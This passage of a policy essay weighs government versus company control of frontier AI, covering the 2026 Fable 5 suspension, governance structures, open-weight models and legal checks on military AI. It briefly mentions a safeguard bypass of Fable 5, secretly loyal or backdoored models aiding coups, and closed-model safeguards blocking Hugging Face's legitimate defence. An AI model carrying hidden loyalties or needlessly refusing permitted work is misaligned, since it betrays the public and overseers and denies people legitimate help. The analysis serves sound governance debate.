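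Ten days later the Commerce Department turned to export controls instead. On the afternoon of June 12 it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using the models Fable 5, which was on general sale, and Mythos 5, its restricted counterpart. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

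The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells Claude, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government disclosed no specific threat that outsiders could weigh against Anthropic's account. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had used export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us".

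On June 26 the department let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the export restrictions on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and give Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. The two sides had negotiated these terms in private.

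Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes a launch limited to around 20 partners, with the government approving each customer. OpenAI described the process more mildly in its announcement, saying that it had told the government which partners were taking part and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. About two weeks later, the administration approved a broad launch.

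The administration reportedly finished the framework for voluntary early access in early August but did not publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to make it public.

On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement sets up no common auditor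 or testing method.

On December 3 the White House announced dates for the first steps. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The board committees aim to meet by the January date. These steps would have more people looking for problems, but each company hires its own auditor, and the auditor reports to that company's board.

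### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Conner writes that they let the president set the standards for a frontier model and decide who gets it early and when the public may have it. Conner also argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the government's request as voluntary two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Lee (2026) reached the same conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* while GPT-5.6 was waiting for approval.

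The Commerce Department's wording supports them. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's June 30 letter, which said that exporting the two models "no longer required" a license. Anthropic had therefore needed one for 18 days.

Still, two cases in one month are thin evidence of a system, and nobody outside the government knows whether it would have stopped OpenAI if the company had refused. An ordinary licensing system also has published standards and a way to appeal. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) points out that the public does not know which models the framework covers, who may read it or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration has something closer to a veto it can use when it likes. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*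 calls this the worst version of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and after the model was already in use.

The legal basis is also weak. Just Security argued in June that the government could not impose mandatory licensing without a new law or existing statutory power. The Commerce Department could cite export law, but the Atlantic Council objects that export controls normally target a defined use, such as building a weapon, and are a poor fit for a service that a whole class of people relies on.

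The critics mostly object to the procedure. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

### The few companies at the front

The Center for American Progress says three American developers have a clear lead, namely OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also building frontier models, as are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

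Anthropic's finances suggest why so few companies build the most capable models. Mowshowitz reports that by the end of June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and, by its own account, had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

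The leading AI companies compete with each other. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to rivals' models catching up with or overtaking its own. A customer who dislikes one company's rules can therefore switch to another, but has few to choose from.

### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Two of the three leading companies have unusual structures that are supposed to keep them from making every decision for profit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They elect and can remove a majority of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trustees do not run the company day to day, so to stop a release they would probably have to persuade the directors or replace them.

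The seven founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes, which counterbalances the Trust, and each has one vote on how to use that block. Employees hold another class of shares, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. These shares carry votes on a few special matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not one focused on AI safety. If fewer than three founders remain in the arrangement for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. After that, the founders' and employees' special shares disappear and the Trust's power over the board matters more.

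OpenAI started as a nonprofit. When it reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the new for-profit company and the right to appoint and remove all of its directors. Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation has a safety committee that can stop the company from releasing a model, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments before they allowed the reorganisation. Those commitments give two publicly accountable officials some leverage over OpenAI, whereas no public official has similar leverage over Anthropic's Trust. But at the time of the reorganisation nearly the same people sat on both OpenAI boards, so the Foundation would largely have been supervising itself.

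In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. They had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff and main investor.

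### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought in many new owners without giving them control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, all holders of the ordinary shares together have only 49.9% of the general votes.

The listing did make Anthropic disclose more. Its prospectus has about 94 pages on risks, including the risk that the company might be unable to insure itself against the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus still plays down the danger. Securities law is meant to protect investors, so it requires a company to disclose what could affect the value of its shares. A company might not have to disclose a secret surveillance contract that made money and broke no law.

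Delaying a product may also lower a listed company's share price. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns more than 240 million shares, so a delay could cost them a great deal. They have enough votes to accept that loss, but whether they would depends on the seven of them. Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus describes using AI to build better AI as essential to keeping up with rivals, and that the company does not plan to slow down unless the whole industry does.

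### Who can be replaced, and who can look inside?

Government control gives the public more power to remove the people in charge. Voters can replace a president and Congress can impeach one, while nobody outside Anthropic can vote out its founders or trustees. But voters choose a president only every four years and based on many issues at once, and a second-term president cannot run again.

A government also has more duties to explain itself than a company does. Courts and congressional committees can demand its records, and officials usually have to give reasons for a new rule. In 2026 the administration avoided much of this scrutiny. It had good reason to classify the tests, since a detailed test of hacking skill could help hackers. But keeping the whole framework secret hid who was making the decisions and what companies could do about them. Companies were not much more open, because they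 choose most of what they publish about their models.

Governments and companies differ most in how easily others can stop them from abusing their control. If a company abuses its control, the government can prosecute it or shut down its product, which the June order showed it can do within hours. If the government abuses its control, a company can sue or refuse to help. Anthropic did both in its dispute with the Pentagon and still lost its two limits. The government also has police and an army, so giving it control of the strongest models would add to the power of the actor that is already hardest to stop.

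### One national project

A single national project would go furthest towards government control. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work.

A single national project could reduce some serious risks. Companies that fear losing to each other have a reason to shorten their safety tests. A single project would not face that pressure at home, although it might still race with China. It would also have fewer sets of model weights to guard. If each of five companies had a 2% chance per year of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be nearly 10%, compared with 2% for a single project with equally good security. The benefit would be smaller if foreign spies all concentrated on that project.

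A single project looks even worse when the threat comes from inside. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the leaders of any given project secretly turn its models to their own ends. With five companies, this is more likely to happen somewhere, but the other four would have comparable models and could help detect and resist the plot. In a country with a single project, nobody else could do this, because its leaders would have the exclusive access that Forethought's report on coups warns about. A secret loyalty in the one national model would also spread to every agency that used it. Merging the companies would therefore make a plot less likely, but any plot that did start would be much more likely to succeed.

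The project would also make it harder to refuse the government, because a company can turn down the government's terms, whereas the head of a national laboratory could only resign. Congress could try to compensate by creating an independent commission, but the Atomic Energy Commission, which it created in 1946, gradually lost custody of nuclear weapons to the military.

### Who gets a dangerous capability first?

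Project Glasswing is an example of a company deciding alone who can use a highly capable model. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release generally, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The company wanted to keep the model away from people who would use it to attack, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. When someone finds a flaw in a common program, its maintainers need time to write a fix and get it to users. If defenders have the model a few months before attackers have anything similar, they can fix many flaws that attackers would otherwise have used.

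This was a sensible use of private control. Anthropic knew the model better than anyone, and it acted without waiting for a law. But it also decided which organisations could protect themselves first, and those it left out had no public body to appeal to.

The government might choose more fairly than a company would. The June order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get help, and a company might overlook them because they are small customers. But the government has its own interests. It restricted Mythos 5 to American organisations, although foreign hospitals use much of the same software. The NSA, whose director decides which models the framework covers, also spies on foreign communications and can use some of the flaws that defenders want to fix. And because the framework is secret, Conner warns, a president could count the Republican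 Party's national committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the Democrats'.

Preventing misuse also requires watching how people use a model after its release, and a company has the advantage of seeing its customers' requests. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours with the American and British governments and others, but still expects that someone will eventually find a general way around them. It therefore keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. This makes the model safer but gives the company a large store of private messages, which a government might later demand.

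A company can only restrain its own models. If three companies refuse to help with a biological weapon and a fourth does not, the three refusals achieve little. A government can impose the same rule on all of them, provided it can recognise a dangerous model. Tech Policy Press explains that training compute is easy to measure but is only a rough screen for danger, because a developer can add dangerous abilities afterwards with little compute.

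Neither government nor company control does much about models that anyone can download. The Trump administration left open-weight models out of its framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and a voluntary arrangement with American companies could hardly have covered Chinese models such as Kimi K3 anyway. Controls on Claude or GPT achieve little against dangers that an open-weight model can already cause, and they delay newer dangers only until an open-weight model catches up.

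### The claim that neither can hold control alone

Amodei writes that AI will soon be so capable that he worries it "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He wants checks on both. For companies, he cites Anthropic's Trust as an example and asks the industry to go further.

This conclusion suits Anthropic. If neither governments nor companies can hold control alone, Anthropic keeps its models and its competitors must accept the kind of rules it already proposes. Its head is not a neutral judge of whether nationalisation is dangerous, because the company might otherwise be nationalised. Altman and other executives have the same interest.

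Amodei's case for limiting government control has support from people with less to gain. Conner and the Atlantic Council, neither of whom builds frontier models, both want Congress to limit what a president can do to a model. The case against leaving everything to companies also has better evidence than Amodei's word. OpenAI's board fired Altman but agreed to reinstate him within five days, and Anthropic's founders can overrule its Trust if the employees agree.

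The four tests favour leaving the models with several companies and giving the government a veto, subject to published rules and court review. A government can stop a company that abuses its position, but a company has little chance of stopping a government that owns the models. Voters would also have some control over the veto, but they have none over a company's board.

The government and the companies will check each other only while their interests differ. In June, Anthropic wanted Fable 5 back on sale, and the administration wanted a say over the company's future models. Each got much of what it wanted in a private settlement, without having to ask Congress or the people who use the models.

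## Would wide access to AI protect citizens?

Most people depend for access to AI on the companies that run the leading models and on the governments that can restrict them. Open-weight models avoid this dependence because anyone can download one, and nobody can take back a downloaded copy. Supporters hope that spreading such models widely will stop any government or company from having abilities that everyone else lacks, but criminals and secret police can download them too.

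### What people gain from holding the weights

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made an influential argument for spreading technology in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Buterin welcomed most new technology but feared that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls the alternative "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". This means developing technology quickly but favouring inventions that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines and secure software, over those that help them attack. According to ChainCatcher, Buterin thinks the darkest periods of history tend to come when attack is much easier than defence. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, explains that a decentralised society that is good at defence discourages attacks, which leaves more room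 for democracy.

The argument for wide access to AI is that many holders can check one another. A small group planning a coup would gain less from a powerful model if its opponents had a comparable one. Journalists could use their own copies to compare a ministry's contracts with its published budget, without any supplier seeing their questions. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recognises these benefits. Users can run an open-weight model privately and adapt it, and its maker cannot change it or switch it off. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, which could not have happened to people running a downloaded model.

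The safeguards on closed models can also hinder the people they are meant to protect. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked closed models for help during a cyberattack, their safeguards blocked the requests. The company instead defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. By the end of July 2026, 235 companies had signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models.

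Access to a model's weights does not show people how its maker trained it. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* points out that makers usually keep the training data and code private, so users cannot check the data for bias. Every copy of a model could therefore be secretly loyal to a particular person or group. Even a model with no secret loyalty may reflect its maker's politics. NIST, the US standards agency, has scored Chinese models on how closely their answers match Communist Party positions.

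### What attackers gain

The maker of an open-weight model cannot close an abuser's account or update copies that people have already downloaded. The UK institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers American and British government tests of Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model. The model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. NIST also reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Even if they had, anyone with the weights could have tried to train the model not to refuse.

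Attackers already use such models. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish a fix in the code before users receive the update, and the fix shows where the flaw was.

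Repressive governments also benefit from wide access. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that were using ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring protests in the West, apparently for Chinese security services. The tool seemed to run on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, which had no way to withdraw it.

Buterin's principle favours releasing a model only if doing so helps defenders more than attackers, which varies by field. Software maintainers can use the same model to find flaws before attackers do, although a hospital that rarely updates its computers stays exposed. Defenders look worse off in biology, because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute even after someone has designed it. Although Buterin is a leading advocate of decentralisation, he wants some central control available. Coinlive reports that he proposed making users, deployers and developers legally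 liable for harm, along with a global "soft pause" on industrial AI hardware that would cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

### How far behind open models are

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). That is the time since a publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, first reached Kimi's score on an index of many tests. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

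Other measures show longer gaps. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. In May, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't tune a model to private test questions they can't see, so the larger figure may be a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. All these comparisons leave out the stronger models that companies have not released.

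Exclusive access to AI is much less dangerous when others lag by a few months rather than by years. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. But if leading companies now improve their models twice as fast as before, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a four-month lag covers as much progress as an eight-month lag once did.

The lag may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that it could reach nine months, because Chinese companies have lost access to rented American chips and find it harder to train on the output of American models. Alibaba did not publish the weights of its newest flagship model. Ding and Anderson report that China has drafted rules that could restrict the use of "world-leading" models abroad. Nobody can recall Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its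 developer does not have to publish a successor. Citizens who rely on open models therefore depend on a few companies and on the governments that regulate them.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot tried to publish a strong model that was not equally strong at hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had found its model was getting better at attacking software, although nobody had set out to teach it to. The skill came from security material in the general training data and from security exercises in the later training. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

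Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and succeeded only if it could run code of its choice on the target. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. But according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. The public therefore still received a far better hacking tool than before.

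The comparison covers hacking, so the effect on the model's general ability is uncertain. Any loss was small enough to leave it competitive with the best closed models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On a long coding test, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3.

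The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* quotes Moonshot as not wanting to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more modest aim than making the model harmless. The model meets that standard on ExploitBench, another hacking test, where it scored 74.7 against 91 for Opus 5.5 and 100 for GPT-6 Astra, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. But because the standard is relative, it permits a more dangerous release every time the closed models improve. Someone with enough compute could also train the model on the missing material.

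### One household, one company and one state

Everyone can download the same weights, but few people have the hardware to run them. Kimi K3, which is the same size as K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a household would need 49 of them just to hold the model. Running it in practice takes at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, and one recommended set-up for serving many users uses at least 64.

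The table compares a household that has one gaming card, a company assumed to have 800 data-centre chips, and a state with 100,000. The last figure is the number of chips in Solstice, a scientific research computer the US Energy Department announced in October 2025.

| Holder | Chips | Copies at 8 chips each | Copies at 64 chips each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household | 1 gaming card | 0 | 0 |
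| Company | 800 | 100 | 12 |
| State | 100,000 | 12,500 | 1,562 |

Each copy can handle many requests at once, which multiplies the company's and the state's capacity but doesn't help the household, which can't run even one copy. The household could run a smaller model instead, but Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on a single data-centre chip scored 40 on a general index, 23 points below the leading model.

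Renting a model is more realistic. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Moonshot's price as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. For $20, a household could have the model read about 7.5 million words, enough to cover years of a town council's minutes. The household would again depend on a supplier, but because the weights are open, several companies can offer the same model, and a customer cut off by one can switch to another.

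One copy of an AI model is enough for some tasks. It can check a budget, find the weak point in a planning decision or draft an appeal, but it can also help one person break into a hospital's network. Other tasks need thousands of copies because the work never stops or has to happen everywhere at the same time. Examples are reading a whole country's messages every day, auditing every donor to an opposition party and coordinating a large fleet of drones. Amodei imagines a state that has 100 million copies of a very capable model and could assign 10 million to intelligence work and another 10 million to military strategy. The number of copies matters less when there is no deadline, because one copy can do in 1,000 days the work that 1,000 copies do in a day.

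Publishing weights therefore helps citizens scrutinise officials and helps small groups carry out attacks, but it does much less to match a state's ability to watch and manage a whole population. Encryption software left citizens and ministries more evenly matched. Citizens can pool their money through newspapers, unions and charities, which would bring them closer to the company in the table than to the state.

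### Public computers and models

A publicly owned computer could give people access to a large model without making them customers of an AI company. Suppose a country provides 8,000 chips, enough for 1,000 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a million people share them equally. If each copy can serve 50 people at once, each person would get about 70 minutes a day, which would be plenty for reading public records or preparing a complaint.

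Some governments have started work on the components of public AI. California's 2025 AI safety law set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model, with its training data and code, so outsiders can examine how its makers built it. They can't do this with Kimi. But the larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Public institutions could close much of the gap in ability by running somebody else's open model, but then they couldn't inspect its training.

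A public computer's main weakness is that the state owns it. Officials could record what people ask or cut off a newspaper that used it to investigate them. A university or library network would be a safer operator than a ministry, provided the law prevented the government from reading users' questions and the operator received several years' funding in advance. People should also be able to use private suppliers, so that no single owner could cut everyone off.

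### A head start for defenders

Staged access gives a model to defenders before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. An open-weight developer can do something similar, but only once per model. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. Such a warning covers only flaws already found, and the Firefox experiment shows what the same model can do with flaws found later.

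The lag between closed and open models also gives defenders time, but it is shrinking for hacking abilities. The Decoder reports that the UK institute put it at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. A large bank may be able to repair its systems in four months, but a small clinic may have no one to install the repairs. Staged access would protect more people if it came with money and technicians for small organizations like the clinic. It also needs a quick way to approve new defenders, since Hugging Face did not know in advance that it would need help.

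### Equal AI against the state

Amodei proposes that anyone who faces adverse government action, such as a regulatory or legal case, should have access to AI at least as capable as whatever the government may use in that case. He suggests three possible legal bases: the law on how federal agencies make decisions, the constitutional right to due process, and the Sixth Amendment right to a lawyer. The Sixth Amendment covers only criminal prosecutions, so a person fighting deportation or a tax demand would need one of the other two.

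This proposal suits tasks that need only one copy of a model. A tax authority may use 10,000 copies to examine a million businesses, but a restaurant owner only has to answer the claim against their own restaurant. With an equally good model, the owner could check the calculations and find the relevant exceptions. If the government had to pay for this help, the right would also make mass enforcement more expensive, because an agency that sent 100,000 demands would have to fund help for up to 100,000 people.

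Even with a model as good as the authority's, the owner would have less information, because the authority has the tax records of every similar restaurant. The owner would need a right to see the evidence behind the claim. If both sides used the same model, they might also get the same wrong answer, so people should be able to choose one from another maker. Their conversations with it would need the same protection as conversations with a lawyer. Amodei's company, Anthropic, could profit from such a right because it sells the kind of AI required.

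The right would do nothing for people who don't know that the government has acted against them. For example, someone whose messages a model has secretly searched would have no reason to ask for help, unlike someone who has to answer a tax demand.

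## How could legislatures, courts and citizens restrain both?

People whom a government secretly targets with AI depend on others to notice when someone breaks the rules and to enforce them. Legislators, lawyers and researchers have proposed many such rules for governments and AI companies. Most would restrain an official or executive who wants to stay within the law, but far fewer would restrain one who is trying to get rid of the rules.

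### Autonomous weapons at home

Amodei proposes that Congress ban both the police and the armed forces from using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 already stops federal troops from enforcing the law in most circumstances. But the Insurrection Act lets the president send them against a rebellion, and neither law mentions machines. Under a ban, a president who wanted to use force against protesters would still have to find soldiers or police officers willing to do it. Forethought tentatively suggests a similar rule, under which autonomous weapons could fight abroad or against invaders, but only human soldiers could put down an insurrection by citizens.

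A law that banned only full autonomy would still allow one loyal officer to approve the targets of 200 drones. To preserve soldiers' power to refuse, Congress would also have to limit how many armed machines one person may command.

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them, though the deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, and it sets no separate limit on using them inside the United States. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons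 Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition. A defense secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

Internal policies can fail because there are too few people to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI. But four of the ten officials said their projects' requirements did not match the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects, some of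 them at an early stage, are too few to show how common these problems are.

The Senate's annual defense bill would turn much of the directive into law. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), it would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, conducting certain kinds of AI surveillance inside the United States, and letting autonomous weapons use lethal force without appropriate human judgment. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act has the same three prohibitions, but it would let the defense secretary waive the one on lethal force in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon made no more errors than a human operator. The defense bill has no such waiver, and it would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it.

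None of the Senate proposals specifies how much time an operator needs to make a real decision. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Ten teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each target. Officers could satisfy a rule requiring human judgment and still approve almost everything the software suggested.

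These defense bills bind only the Pentagon, so they would not stop immigration officers or a city police force from using armed drones. Congress would need to pass a separate law to do that.

### A warrant for purchased data

Requiring agencies to get a warrant before they buy personal records would close the data-broker gap. The House passed a bill to do this, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

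The rule would be hard to enforce because an illegal purchase of location data may leave only an invoice. Unlike someone arrested illegally, the people whose data was bought might not know about it. Judges could refuse to admit the data as evidence, which would deter prosecutors but not an agency that wanted to intimidate people without putting them on trial. Congress could require brokers to tell a court or an independent inspector about every sale to the government, so that someone outside the agency had a record.

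A government can also weaken a surveillance law by interpreting it in secret. For years the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a law that covered records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court accepted this broad reading of "relevant", and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not allow the programme.

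### Court orders and an off switch

Judges can order a government to stop, but they have no troops to enforce the order. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had unlawfully seized the country's steel mills, and Truman promptly gave them back. In 1861 Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the army to bring John Merryman, a prisoner at Fort McHenry in Baltimore, to court. The fort's commander refused, citing President Lincoln's authority, and the marshal Taney sent didn't get past the gate. Today's federal marshals work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

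Amodei's proposed off switch would let judges or a legal review panel disable an automated force directly, without needing a commander to obey them. In one design, the judges would send a stop signal, but some drones cannot receive one. The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia, for example, had no antennas for this. In another design, each weapon would carry a permission that expired after, say, 24 hours unless the judges renewed it. A drone without a current permission could not take off, but an enemy might then disarm the country by attacking the court's computers.

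That is probably too great a risk for defence against a foreign army. The risk is easier to accept for machines stationed at home, because police officers could take over while the judges considered the case. Even then, whoever writes the machines' software could remove the switch in an update, so technicians who answer to the courts would have to inspect the software regularly. Judges also usually wait for somebody to bring a case, which takes days or weeks, but a coup might be over in hours.

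### Machines that refuse illegal orders

If machines replace soldiers who might have refused an illegal order, developers could try to train the machines to refuse it. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose more generally that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, should refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit the people they work for. They call agents that are loyal to their users but indifferent to the law "AI henchmen". As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, the proposal builds on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An employee who commits fraud for an employer remains responsible for it, which makes it harder for employers to profit by having others break the law for them.

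AI may not be able to do this reliably. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested models on the rules of an American manual for legal citations. It argues that if models can't follow rules like these, they are unlikely to follow laws whose meaning people dispute. That inference seems too strong, since a model may misplace a comma in a citation and still recognise that shooting unarmed protesters is a crime. Models have also improved since. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises a more serious worry, that a model might obey the letter of a law while defeating its purpose.

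If AI systems are built to follow the law, someone also has to decide what the law is. On June 12, 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that President Trump had unlawfully taken control of the state's National Guard, which he had sent to Los Angeles during protests. An appeals court suspended the ruling within hours. A law-following system deployed with the Guard that evening would have had to take account of both decisions and determine which one applied.

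An AI system's makers could tell it to accept the executive branch's view of the law. But an executive order of February 2025 requires federal employees to treat the interpretations of the president and the attorney general as controlling. A system trained on that principle would carry out anything the president's lawyers had approved, so in practice it would be loyal only to the president. If it relied on its own reading of the law instead, its training would settle legal disputes that belong in court.

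Military law offers a possible compromise: soldiers may generally presume that an order is lawful, but they must refuse one that is plainly illegal, such as an order to kill prisoners. A machine could likewise refuse plain crimes, follow binding court rulings even if the president's lawyers disagreed, and refer doubtful cases to several officials. This would block the crudest kind of coup, but it wouldn't prevent legal abuses. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that some actions that are harmless when people do them become harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a police officer can legally read a stranger's public posts, and the law may not distinguish this from a model reading everyone's. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law, and law-following machines would then enforce the new one.

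A machine could be allowed to refuse its commander and still remain under human control if it could only refuse to use force. It could decline to fire, but it could never open fire, or resist being stopped or shut down, on the grounds that the law required it. If an air-defence machine wrongly refused to fire, people would still die, so this rule suits machines that police a city better than those that shoot down missiles.

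### Suppliers, auditors and whistleblowers

A secret loyalty could defeat this training, because the machine would behave lawfully until it mattered. Forethought therefore recommends that armed forces use AI from several independent companies to develop their systems, and that no individual control enough machines to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers, or need approval from more than one senior official. But separate suppliers offer little protection if they all use the same company's model to write their software, since that model could plant the same flaw in every system.

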